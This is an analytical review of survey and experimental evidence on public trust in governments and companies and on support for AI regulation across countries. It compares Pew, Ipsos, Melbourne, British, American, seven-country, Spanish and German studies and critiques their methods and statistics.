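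Companies scored higher than governments in both groups of countries, the opposite of what Ipsos found. As in American polls, companies did better when the question was about developing AI. "Moderate" was also the middle of five answers in the Melbourne survey, so counting it as confidence makes every institution's rating look high.

Confidence in big technology companies ranged from 46% in New Zealand to over 90% in China, Nigeria, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. The countries with the highest confidence in the government included Norway and Singapore as well as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In the United States, Japan, Italy, Argentina and nine other countries, at least half of respondents had little confidence in the government.

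When Gillespie and colleagues asked who should regulate AI, people could agree with as many options as they liked. International law was the most popular, at 76%. Regulation shared between industry, government and existing regulators had 71% support, and regulation by the government or existing regulators had 69%. A dedicated, independent AI regulator came last, one point below regulation by the AI industry itself, though 64% still supported it and 21% were neutral. This is surprising because independent experts do well in American polls. People who think existing regulators could do the job may see a new one as needless bureaucracy.

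An earlier wave of the same research, from late 2022, covered 17 countries just before the release of ChatGPT. In those countries, trust in AI systems fell and worry rose over the next two years, but the share who thought AI needed regulation was 71% in both surveys. Views of existing laws changed in some countries. In Germany, the share who considered them adequate fell from 41% to 31%.

### Britain

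British surveys show the combination of distrust and demand for regulation in more detail. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that works on the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have run the same survey twice. The first, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), covered more than 4,000 adults in November 2022. The second, two years later, covered 3,513 people and recruited extra participants from three groups that polls tend to miss: people on low incomes, people with little internet access, and ethnic minorities.

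Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% of respondents in the second survey said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the first. NatCen, a British social research organisation, describes the 72% as support for laws regulating AI, but comfort and support are different. Someone could find laws reassuring without thinking them worth their drawbacks, or want strict laws and still be very uncomfortable with AI.

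The survey also found that 88% of British respondents thought it was important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product "deemed to pose a risk of serious harm". In the United States, 81% agreed when Verasight asked a similar question, so British and American people seem to accept the principle about equally, at least when the risk is already established.

More than 75% wanted the government or independent regulators to oversee AI safety, rather than private companies alone. NatCen reports that 58% wanted an independent regulator, so many people must have been content with government oversight.

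In a separate poll that the Ada Lovelace Institute published in December 2025, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Much of the gap between 58% and 89% probably comes from how the questions were asked, since more people will support a proposal than will name it as their own choice. The institute campaigns for stronger AI regulation, so its wording deserves attention, but no plausible change of wording would reduce 89% to a minority.

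Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a post on a marketing blog, reports that 44% of the public trusted tech companies in the poll. The difference between this figure and Ipsos's 33% doesn't show that British trust had risen, because Ipsos asked about protecting personal data, and people can think a company careless with data but reliable in other ways.

British trust in government on AI also varies with the question. In 2025, 57% of British respondents to Pew's survey trusted the United Kingdom to regulate AI effectively, while 39% in Ipsos's survey trusted the government to regulate it responsibly. In a poll for the innovation charity Nesta, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). An analyst could therefore conclude that Britain does or doesn't trust its government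 on AI, depending on which result they chose. In a YouGov survey of December 2025, 75% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, and 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions.

British people are less hostile to government than Americans are, but they are similarly wary of companies and just as keen on regulation. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, also found that people in many countries generally support regulating AI and have low to moderate trust in the companies and governments that would have to carry it out.

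### Why national figures are hard to compare

Pew and Ipsos surveyed 21 of the same countries within months of each other, but the correlation between their figures for trust in one's own country or government is only about 0.3. Hungary scored 56% with Pew and 33% with Ipsos, while Argentina scored 33% with Pew and 61% with Ipsos. If the surveys measured the same thing, they should rank the countries in much the same order.

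Wording explains some of the difference between the Ipsos and Pew results. Ipsos asked about the government and Pew named the country, so a Hungarian who disliked Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, might have distrusted "the government of Hungary" but not "Hungary". This can't explain Argentina, where trust was 28 points higher in the Ipsos survey. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 23% of Argentines chose it, but that accounts for only part of the gap.

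Sampling is another problem. Ipsos warns that its respondents in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and several other countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Its Indian sample covered only part of the urban population. In the Melbourne survey, which was entirely online, 87% of Indian respondents had a university degree. The differences between countries remained when Gillespie and colleagues held age and education constant. But this check relies on the few respondents without degrees, who may not represent others with the same education. For example, an Indian farm worker who joins an online survey panel is probably not typical of Indian farm workers.

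This could distort the results on regulation as well as trust. Across the Melbourne survey, 54% of people with high incomes thought AI needed regulation, compared with at least 72% of everyone else. Younger people were also less likely to think so. Samples with too many young, well-off people will therefore make a country look less interested in regulation than it is.

Another difficulty is that many respondents in surveys that reach poorer and more rural people have never heard of AI. In Pew's Indian sample, 35% had heard or read nothing about it and another 19% didn't answer. Since 89% trusted India to regulate AI effectively, at least 43% of Indian adults trusted it to do so but didn't say they had heard of AI. Pew gave them a one-sentence description of AI first, but their answers must largely reflect how they feel about India.

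People in different countries also use the answer options differently. Of the 30 nationalities in the Ipsos survey, the Japanese were the least likely to agree that AI made them nervous (29%) and the least likely to agree that companies should disclose their use of AI (66%). They were also near the bottom on trusting companies and the government. Some of Japan's apparent distrust may be a reluctance to agree with survey statements. Indonesia's high trust is harder to attribute to a habit of agreeing, because only 43% of Indonesians agreed that AI made them nervous.

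Fear is a more serious problem under authoritarian governments. People in China or Saudi Arabia who are asked about their confidence in the government have reason to give the safe answer, particularly online, where they can't know who will see it. Researchers sometimes avoid this problem with a list experiment. They show one group several harmless statements and another group the same statements plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages shows how common the sensitive opinion is without revealing who holds it. The figures for these countries come from direct questions, so they are better treated as upper limits on people's confidence.

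Translation also adds some uncertainty. For the Melbourne survey, one translator put the questions into each language and another translated them back into English to catch mistakes, but this check can't create distinctions that a language lacks. For example, Pew has asked Americans about "confidence" in some surveys and "trust" in others, whereas a French questionnaire would normally use *confiance* for both.

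Small differences in countries' ranks mean very little, but large differences that appear in several surveys are more reliable. For example, in both the Pew and Ipsos surveys, Indonesians trust their government on AI much more than Americans or Japanese people trust theirs.

### Whether low-trust countries want less regulation

Ipsos asked people in all 30 countries whether products and services that use AI should have to disclose it. Required disclosure is a mild form of regulation, but the answers can be compared directly with trust in government because the same people answered both questions. In the United States and Hungary, where few people trusted the government, 79% and 82% wanted disclosure. In Singapore, where most people trusted the government, 83% wanted it.

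Across the 30 countries, the correlation between trust in government and support for disclosure is about 0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few countries. Without Japan, it drops to about 0.1. Support also varied little, since it was at least 66% in every country. Governments need little skill to administer a disclosure rule, so trust might matter more for a system such as licensing, in which officials would have to judge how dangerous each model was.

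The broader question in the Melbourne survey also does not suggest that distrustful countries want less regulation. Overall, 70% of respondents thought AI needed regulation and 17% thought it did not. Support for regulation was lowest in India (48%) and the United Arab Emirates (57%), where confidence in the government was among the highest in the world. More than half of respondents in both countries thought AI was already regulated too much. Support was highest in Finland (86%), where no more than a third of respondents thought existing laws were adequate.

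People probably want AI regulation when they think their current protection is too weak, and Finns may be more likely than Indians to think so. This explanation is more plausible than the theory by Aghion and colleagues that distrust creates demand for regulation, although that theory seems to fit at first. Nordic countries score well on trust in other people, so under that theory Finland should be among the countries least interested in regulating AI. Finns may also expect more of their laws in general.

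Trust may still matter to what individuals want, because a relationship can hold among people within each country and disappear in comparisons of national averages. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which optimism about governments' use of AI is more closely associated with trust in public institutions among individuals than among countries. Similarly, in both Finland and India, people who trust their government might want AI regulation more than their distrustful compatriots do, even though India as a whole trusts its government more than most countries do and wants regulation less.

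## Does trust predict support for regulation?

Studies that compare individuals within a country have produced mixed results on whether people who trust government more also support AI regulation more. In one American survey, people with more trust in government were more supportive of slowing AI down, but only when the researchers controlled for trust in companies and in AI itself. Three other surveys found no clear relationship between trust in national government and support for regulation. Where researchers have measured perceived risk, it has predicted support for regulation better than trust in government or companies.

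### Trust and support for a slowdown

The strongest evidence that trust in government matters comes from Bullock and colleagues, who used a survey of 1,099 Americans from May to July 2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4. They measured support for a slowdown and support for bans, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The slowdown measure combined views on public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The bans measure combined views on banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient AI. Both averaged between 4.7 and 4.8, so the typical respondent leaned slightly towards restriction.

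The index of trust in companies combined three answers: how much people trusted the companies, whether they trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", and whether they trusted an AI's creators to control all its current and future versions. Trust in AI was the average of people's trust in chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI.

The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when each factor rises by one standard deviation. The regressions also hold age, gender, income, education, race, politics and exposure to AI constant.

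| | Slowdown, without perceived risk | Slowdown, with perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Bans, with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (index) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

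Only the 0.05 coefficient is too small to distinguish from zero. The coefficient of 0.23 means that someone whose trust in government is one standard deviation above average should score about 0.36 points higher on the seven-point slowdown scale than an otherwise similar person with average trust.

### How −0.05 becomes 0.23

In the raw answers, Americans' trust in government is almost unrelated to their support for slowing AI down. The correlation between the index of trust in government and support for a slowdown is −0.05.

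The positive coefficient appears because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.50), and people who trust the companies tend to oppose a slowdown (−0.41). When every variable is in standard deviations, the coefficient for trust in government (G) on support (S), with trust in companies (C) held constant, is

(r_GS − r_GC × r_CS) / (1 − r_GC²)

where each r is the correlation between the two variables in its subscript. With the published correlations, this gives

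(−0.05 + 0.50 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.50²) = 0.155 / 0.75 ≈ 0.21

People one standard deviation above average in trust in government are typically half a standard deviation above average in trust in companies. From their trust in companies alone, we would expect their support for a slowdown to be about 0.2 standard deviations below average, but it is only 0.05 below. The positive coefficient for trust in government accounts for the difference. The denominator is needed because only three-quarters of the variation in trust in government is independent of trust in companies.

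The calculation also works in reverse with all three kinds of trust. Trust in government has a correlation of 0.39 with trust in AI, so the published coefficients should add up to the raw correlation:

0.23 − 0.50 × 0.27 − 0.39 × 0.37 ≈ −0.05

They do. Statisticians call this suppression, because one variable hides another's relationship with the outcome until the analyst holds it constant.

The claim that trust in government "raises" support for regulation needs two qualifications. First, the 0.23 compares people who trust companies and AI equally but differ in their trust in government. We can infer little from it about what would happen if trust in institutions rose generally, since greater trust in companies might go with less support for regulation and cancel out the gain. Second, the calculation doesn't show that trust causes support. Bullock and colleagues worded their hypotheses causally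 ("Government trust increases the support of softer AI regulation") and marked them as supported, but they also acknowledged that their data could not test causal relationships.

### Trusting governments or believing they have the power

The result also depends on how the survey measured trust in government. The index averages a direct question about trust with two about governments' power to regulate AI. The direct question has a correlation of −0.28 with support for a slowdown and 0.68 with trust in companies. Putting these into the same formula gives

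(−0.28 + 0.68 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.68²) ≈ 0

Bullock and colleagues repeated their full regression, which also held trust in AI constant, with the direct question alone. The coefficient was 0.09, which is still statistically significant but less than half of 0.23.

The published averages, spreads and correlations are enough to calculate results for the two questions about power without the direct question about trust. Combined, the two questions have a correlation of about +0.07 with support for a slowdown, which rises to about 0.2 when trust in companies is held constant. Most of the positive result therefore comes from people who believe that governments are able to regulate AI, not from people who say they trust governments.

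This may be because people see little point in asking for rules they think nobody could enforce. The question format could also contribute. For one of the questions about power and all the questions about slowdowns and bans, people rated how far they agreed with a statement. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement in a survey, so they would score high on both. Either way, the result is weak evidence that raising trust in government would increase demand for regulation.

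The same coefficients give a rough estimate of how much people who trust neither institution support a slowdown. The table below shows expected support on a scale from 1 to 7. "Low" and "high" trust mean one standard deviation below and above average, and the estimates assume people are average in all other respects.

| Trust in government | Trust in companies and AI | Expected support, using the index | Expected support, using the direct question |
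|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| High | Low | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Low | High | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| High | High | 4.2 | 4.0 |

People who distrust everything on the list want a slowdown more than the average American, who scores 4.8. Most of the difference comes from their distrust of AI. Someone who distrusts the government and the companies equally but has average trust in AI should score about 4.9, because the effects of those two kinds of distrust nearly cancel out. The mixed combinations in the middle rows are the least common, since people who trust one of the three tend to trust the others.

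### Perceived risk

The survey measured perceived risk by asking people how strongly they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that it might harm them personally, other people in the United States, or future generations. Agreement was lowest for extinction (an average of 3.9 out of 7) and highest for harm to future generations (5.1).

Perceived risk correlates at 0.60 with support for a slowdown, so it alone accounts for 36% of the variation. All three kinds of trust, together with demographics, politics and exposure to AI, account for 28%. For bans, perceived risk accounts for 41% and the other factors together account for 20%.

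Adding perceived risk to the regression roughly halves the coefficients for trust in companies and in AI on support for a slowdown. The interpretation depends on whether trust affects perceived risk or perceived risk affects trust. If trusting the companies makes people feel safe, and feeling safe makes a slowdown seem unnecessary, then holding perceived risk constant removes part of trust's real effect, and the original −0.27 is the better estimate. If people who fear AI come to distrust its makers, the −0.27 exaggerates the effect of trust. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may affect support mainly through perceived risk, which is plausible, but a survey that questions people once can't rule out that perceived risk affects trust instead.

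The results for the direct question about government fit the associationist view, in which people's general opinion of AI shapes their answers about its regulators. People who saw more risk in AI trusted governments less (−0.31). Holding perceived risk alone constant shrinks the correlation between trust in government and support for a slowdown from −0.28 to about −0.10. Most of the link between distrust of government and support for a slowdown therefore overlaps with perceived risk.

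The link between perceived risk and support for bans is less informative than the figures suggest, because the questions measure nearly the same opinion. Someone who agrees that AI is likely to cause human extinction has practically said that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans. The link with support for slowing development is more informative, since a person could want a slowdown to protect jobs or privacy without expecting a catastrophe.

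### Seven countries in 2025

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a much larger survey, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.3. The survey was mainly designed for an experiment on how people want AI governed, but the paper also examines which respondents supported regulation in general.

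The analysis divides respondents into low, neutral and high groups for trust in their national government, trust in technology companies and perceived risk. The high-knowledge group is the 23% who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, one of which was to identify Anthropic as an AI company. The regression compares people within the same country and holds age, gender, education, income, occupation and ideology constant.

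| High group compared with low group | Difference in support, in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.28 |
| Trust in technology companies | 0.13 | −0.02 to 0.29 |
| Perceived risk | 0.63 | 0.49 to 0.78 |
| Knowledge of AI | 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.35 |

Neither kind of trust has a statistically significant link with support for regulation at the 5% level. The published table marks the figure for technology companies with an asterisk, which the caption defines as significance at the 5% level, but the standard errors show that one asterisk stands for the 10% level.

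Trust in companies does have a statistically significant effect in a second analysis, which measured only whether people agreed at all that AI requires regulation. People with high trust in technology companies had about 30% higher odds of agreeing than people with low trust. The American survey found the opposite for slowdowns and bans, so trust in companies doesn't reduce support for every kind of regulation.

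Although this result is not statistically significant, the survey is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the American index suggested. People in the high and low groups for trust in government are probably about two standard deviations apart. If the index's 0.23 applied here, the gap in support between them would be about 0.75 points, far above the upper limit of 0.28. The 0.09 from the direct question would imply a gap of about 0.3 points, only just outside the range, so trust in government could still have a small positive effect in these countries.

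The survey is less precise than its size implies. Few people with little education joined the online panels in some countries, so the researchers had to give very large weights to those who did. One respondent in India counts as more than 17 people. By the usual formula, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much precision as 300 equally weighted ones, and the South African sample provides about the same. About 39% of all respondents also failed a fairly demanding attention check, and careless answers tend to weaken the correlations between questions.

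Surprisingly, people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity were more supportive of regulation than those with neutral views on whether it was a risk or an opportunity, by 0.21 points. Some of the neutral group probably had no real opinion and chose the middle answer to both questions. Even so, people don't have to be afraid of AI to want it regulated, and enthusiasts may see rules as part of making it succeed.

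Better-informed people were also more supportive of regulation, even with education held constant, so support does not appear to come mainly from ignorance of the technology. Education and income were also strongly linked to support, which was more than 0.6 points higher in the high groups than in the low groups. The University of Melbourne's 47-country survey found the opposite pattern for income. One possible reason is that Lundgren and Tallberg compared people only with others in the same country, whereas high earners in the Melbourne survey may have been concentrated in countries where fewer people want regulation.

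Lundgren and Tallberg registered their experiment's hypotheses in advance, but this analysis was exploratory. That matters less for the lack of a link with trust in government, which they had no obvious reason to look for, than for surprising positive findings.

### Spain and trust in the European Union

Trust may matter more when it is trust in the institution that writes the rules. In Europe this is largely the EU, whose AI Act sets requirements for AI systems based on how risky their uses are. *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trust in European institutions predicts support for AI regulation better than trust in national ones. In an online survey from April 2025, 1,269 Spanish adults rated from 0 to 10 how much they supported regulating AI to prevent social, economic and ethical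 risks. The average was 6.9, and almost a third chose 10.

Each extra point of trust in the European Parliament, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.095 points more support. Feeling that the EU's values were close to one's own had a slightly stronger link, at 0.148 for each point. Trust in Spain's Congress of Deputies, the lower house of its parliament, did not predict support (−0.007 for each point), and neither did satisfaction with the Spanish government or closeness to its values.

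In a separate analysis, the odds of opposing regulation rather than supporting it were 17% lower for each extra point of trust in the European Parliament. Trust in Congress again made no difference.

The study concludes that support for AI regulation depends more on trust in Europe than on trust in national institutions. The evidence is stronger for values than for trust. In the main regression, the coefficient for trust in the European Parliament is 0.095, which is significant at about the 4% level, not the 1% the paper reports. The coefficient for the national parliament is close to zero, but each has a standard error of 0.045, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Spaniards who trust one parliament also tend to trust the other, which makes the separate effects harder to estimate.

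Views on state intervention predicted support for AI regulation far better than any kind of trust did. Miranda Olivares and colleagues measured these views by asking whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, limit climate change even if that slows economic growth, and regulate rents. With everything else in the regression held constant, these views correlate at about 0.35 with support, compared with about 0.09 for closeness to EU values and 0.06 for trust in the European Parliament.

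Part of this strong link may come from the questionnaire. The questions about providing for everyone, climate and rents used the same introduction and 0-to-10 scale as the one about AI. People who give high scores to everything on such a list would create a correlation whatever the policies were. Even so, it makes sense that someone who wants the state to regulate rents would also want it to regulate AI, even without much confidence in the politicians involved. People's general left-right position did not help predict support once the researchers controlled for views on the state.

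Spaniards who preferred decisions by experts to decisions by the government were also more supportive of AI regulation. Those who thought politicians competent were, if anything, slightly less supportive, perhaps because they felt that politicians were already handling matters well. The survey had no questions about trust in AI companies or perceived risk, so it can't show whether either of these hides an effect of trust in national institutions, as trust in companies did in the American data.

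### Earlier evidence from Germany

In a survey that predates ChatGPT, König, Wurster and Siewert (2023, *Sustainability challenges of artificial intelligence and Citizens' regulatory preferences*) found no link between trust in national institutions and support for regulation. They asked 1,025 Germans about regulating the transparency and energy use of AI assistants. Respondents rated six measures, which fell into two groups in the analysis: soft regulation (information, labels and positive incentives) and hard regulation (negative incentives, legal standards and bans).

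On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 3.8 or 3.9 for soft regulation and 3.5 or 3.6 for hard regulation. Neither trust in the government nor trust in parliament predicted support for either type. People who thought the parties in parliament were competent to regulate these aspects of AI were more supportive of soft regulation, but not of hard regulation. There was no such link with soft regulation when the researchers counted only the parties in government.

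Trust in technology companies was also associated with support for soft regulation, but it had no clear link with support for hard regulation. The likely reason is that people who trust the companies expect them to respond honestly to labels and incentives. König and colleagues point out that companies that lost the public's trust would therefore not necessarily face demands for stricter rules.

The best predictor was concern for the living conditions of future generations, which was associated with more support for both soft and hard regulation. The questions measuring it came from a scale about environmental concern, so it isn't the same as perceived risk from AI. But it predicted support for regulating AI's transparency as well as its energy use, so it seems to reflect a broader concern about the future.

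*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people, conducted for the German government. It uses a Bayesian network, which maps how answers depend on one another and links two answers directly only if other answers don't account for the connection. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political leanings and on whether they considered the EU's planned rules appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. The second link is not very surprising, since people who find a proposed law too strict presumably favour legal requirements less in general.

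A Bayesian network would be a good way to test whether trust is linked to support for regulation independently of perceived risk. But Cremaschi and colleagues' data included no question about trust in institutions, so their study can't answer this question.

Miranda Olivares and colleagues nonetheless cite both German papers as evidence that trust matters. They cite König and colleagues as showing that people with little trust in national institutions prefer soft regulation or none, but this was a hypothesis that König and colleagues rejected because of their results. They also cite Cremaschi and colleagues for the claim that trusting people are more likely to accept the regulation of AI in public life, but the original sentence was about accepting AI itself in public life, and it came from a review of other people's research. The evidence that trust in government increases support for AI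 regulation is therefore weaker than the number of citations suggests.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Country | Trust in | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues | United States | Governments (index) | Slowdown, bans | More support |
| | | Governments (direct question) | Slowdown, bans | Slightly more support |
| | | AI companies | Slowdown | Less support |
| | | AI companies | Bans | Less support, but no clear link with perceived risk held constant |
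| Lundgren and Tallberg | Seven countries | National government | AI requires regulation | No clear link |
| | | Technology companies | AI requires regulation | No clear link, or slightly more support |
| Miranda Olivares and colleagues | Spain | Congress of Deputies | Regulation to prevent risks | No link |
| | | European Parliament | Regulation to prevent risks | Slightly more support |
| König and colleagues | Germany | Government, parliament | Soft and hard regulation | No link |
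| | | Technology companies | Soft regulation | More support |
| | | Technology companies | Hard regulation | No clear link |

The results on trust in companies differ largely because they concern support for different policies. A slowdown would stop companies from doing what they want, so people who trust them have a reason to oppose it. Labels and incentives leave companies mostly free to act, and people who trust them expect this to be enough. Someone who agrees that "AI requires regulation" could have either kind of policy in mind, so if trust in companies goes with less support for strict rules and more support for mild ones, the two tendencies may cancel out. Bans fit this explanation less well, because they are stricter than a slowdown but had a weaker link with trust in companies. The proposed bans concerned AI that did not yet exist, so people may have judged them more by their fears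 about the future than by their opinion of today's companies.

For government, how trust is measured seems to matter more. General trust in a national government or parliament had no clear link with support in any study. The positive results came from questions about governments' role in AI, or about a parliament that was helping to write AI law. This fits the shortcut theory, but even these effects are small, and the questions most specific to AI were more about governments' power than their trustworthiness.

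The studies also control for different variables. In the American data, trust in government is linked to support for regulation only after controlling for trust in companies and AI, which the Spanish survey did not measure. But this can't explain all of the disagreement, because Lundgren and Tallberg controlled for trust in technology companies and perceived risk and still found no clear link with trust in government.

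Trust may predict support for regulation poorly in the seven-country survey because a single question about an unspecified policy is a noisy measure. Some of the variation in answers reflects how people use the scale or how closely they were paying attention, which trust can't predict. This is a likelier explanation than near-universal support for regulation. If almost everyone had given the same answer, there would be no differences for trust to predict, but answers varied about as much (a standard deviation of 1.63) as support for a slowdown did in the American survey (1.56).

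AI regulation also requires little sacrifice from most respondents. Bullock and colleagues cite research in which trust in government increases support for environmental policies, including taxes that people would pay themselves. Under the shortcut theory, trust should matter most when a policy requires this kind of sacrifice, but none of the AI studies included a question about one, such as higher prices for AI services or a longer wait for a new medicine.

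The effect of trust may also depend on whether the government favors regulation. When Americans answered the 2023 survey, the Biden administration was pressing AI companies to make safety commitments, and people who trusted the government may have been following its lead. The same survey could produce a smaller or even negative coefficient for trust in government if it were repeated after the partisan reversal in Pew's results and under a president much less inclined to regulate. The seven-country analysis averages across governments with very different AI policies, so positive and negative effects could cancel out.

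Reverse causation could also hide an effect of trust on support. People who distrust the government because it hasn't passed strict rules lower the measured correlation between trust and support, even if trust makes other people more willing to accept regulation. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly and see whether their support changes after their trust does, as Devine did for redistribution in Switzerland.

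The main regressions also treat the effect of trust in government as the same for everyone, so they can't test the demand theory's prediction that it matters mainly among people who are undecided about the companies. Testing this would take only one extra term, the product of trust in government and trust in the companies, and the American and seven-country surveys already contain the necessary data.

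## What survey experiments show

Unlike regressions, experiments can establish whether trust changes people's views on regulation. Researchers randomly assign people to see different material, so the groups differ only by chance beforehand. Experiments on AI have found that people care much more about the purpose of a rule than about whether a government or a company writes it, and that official approval can make people trust an AI product more. Nobody seems to have tested whether changing people's trust in AI companies or government changes their support for AI regulation.

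### How a conjoint experiment works

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between two packages whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg included one in their seven-country survey to find out what kind of AI regulation people want. This is a sample pair of proposals:

| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
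| Its developers would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

Researchers can learn little from a single answer, since someone who picks Proposal 1 might want safety, government rules or national rules. But the features vary at random, so safety proposals are no more likely than innovation proposals to come from a government or to apply nationally. If people choose safety proposals more often across thousands of pairs, the objective must be the reason.

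Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field. They then chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

### What a rule is for and who writes it

Respondents chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12.5 points. They chose 51.4% of government proposals and 48.6% of company ones, a gap of 2.9 points, and preferred international rules to national ones by the same margin. The safety gap was roughly four times as large as each of the other two. These shares come from the paper's published regression, and its summary gives the safety gap as 12 points.

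The shares understate how often safety beats innovation head to head, because in many pairs both proposals had the same objective. Three features with two options each make eight possible proposals, and the software never paired a proposal with an identical one. Of a safety proposal's seven possible opponents, three also aim at safety, and in those pairs safety proposals win exactly half of the contests by definition. If q is the share who choose safety when only one proposal offers it, then

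0.563 = (3/7 × 0.5) + (4/7 × q)

which gives a q of about 0.61. Safety therefore beats innovation by about 61% to 39%, whereas government beats companies by only about 52.5% to 47.5%.

Government's lead is also fragile. Respondents chose the proposal shown first 55.8% of the time, so position on the screen affected their choices more than who wrote the rules. Random assignment keeps this from biasing the results. The preference for government was 4 points larger in the second set of pairs than in the first, and 3 points larger in the third. Since the overall gap is 2.9 points, there must have been almost no preference for government in the first set.

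### Companies versus regulators

In the conjoint experiment, Americans preferred government proposals by only 2.8 points. When Verasight polled Americans on who should have the final say in safety disputes, they favoured the government over the companies by about three to one. The small gap in the experiment suggests that opinion polls may overstate how much the public wants regulators rather than companies in charge.

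Verasight's question described a dispute over safety, while each conjoint proposal stated its purpose. People may prefer government rules mainly because they expect companies to write rules that suit themselves, and a company proposal aimed at safety would remove much of that worry. The regression predicts that people in the seven countries would choose a national safety rule written by companies 53% of the time, and a national innovation rule written by governments 44% of the time. Outside an experiment, many people would doubt the company's stated purpose. Only 9% of Americans told Verasight that the industry's proposals were mainly meant to protect the public.

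Respondents with no preference had to choose anyway, so the near-even split doesn't mean that almost half of people want self-regulation. Strong preferences in opposite directions could also have produced a near-even split. The experiment varied who would develop the rules, not who would enforce them, so it can't show what people think of rules that companies draft and a public inspectorate enforces.

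Trust was somewhat related to these choices. Respondents with more confidence in their government preferred government rules more strongly, while those with more confidence in technology companies preferred them only slightly. Lundgren and Tallberg measured trust after the choices and did not vary it at random, so this is only a correlation. They also found no clear link between trust in government and general support for regulation, so trust may matter more to who people think should write the rules than to whether they want rules at all.

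### Differences by country and field

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A negative figure means that people preferred the second option.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
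| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |

\* Too small to distinguish from zero at the 5% level.

People preferred government rules in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. China contributes a lot to the overall result, and the average gap in the other six countries is only 1.6 points. Some Chinese respondents may have been wary of choosing against the government, though choosing between packages makes this somewhat less risky because they could have had other reasons for their choice.

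The paper reports a preference for safety in every country, but says it is not statistically significant in China. Its figures show that the preference in India is not significant either, though it comes close. Both results become significant without the survey weights, which are very uneven in India.

The safety gap was between 12 and 14 points in all three fields. The preference for government was 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare, with no clear preference for the workplace. Governments are the main users of AI in policing and warfare, while companies are the main users in the workplace, so people seem somewhat more willing to let the users of AI write their own rules. This could make it harder to build support for independent oversight. Opinions could differ on the development of advanced AI, which was not one of the three fields.

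The proposals were hypothetical and described no drawbacks, such as higher prices, slower medical progress or a tax to pay for inspectors. Even the least popular combination, a national innovation rule written by companies, had a predicted rating of about 4.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for the most popular. People who approve of nearly every hypothetical proposal may be much more selective about real laws.

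### Arguments, news and messengers

In other experiments, researchers try to change people's minds about AI and then measure what those people want done. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, and others read nothing.

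Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted job losses and promised to protect workers, raised this share by 6.7 percentage points. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But "intervene" could include subsidising AI. When respondents chose specific policies, each statement raised support for tougher rules on big technology companies by a similar small amount.

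The effects also seem to have been short-lived. When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. If the groups were about equal in size, this follow-up would probably have detected a lasting effect of 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size.

The study also measured whether people would act on their opinions. About 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on AI and automation, but only around 3% of the sample signed one on Change.org. The link appeared only at the end of the survey, which may explain part of the drop. The balanced statement increased demand for intervention but made people 3.5 points less willing to sign any petition.

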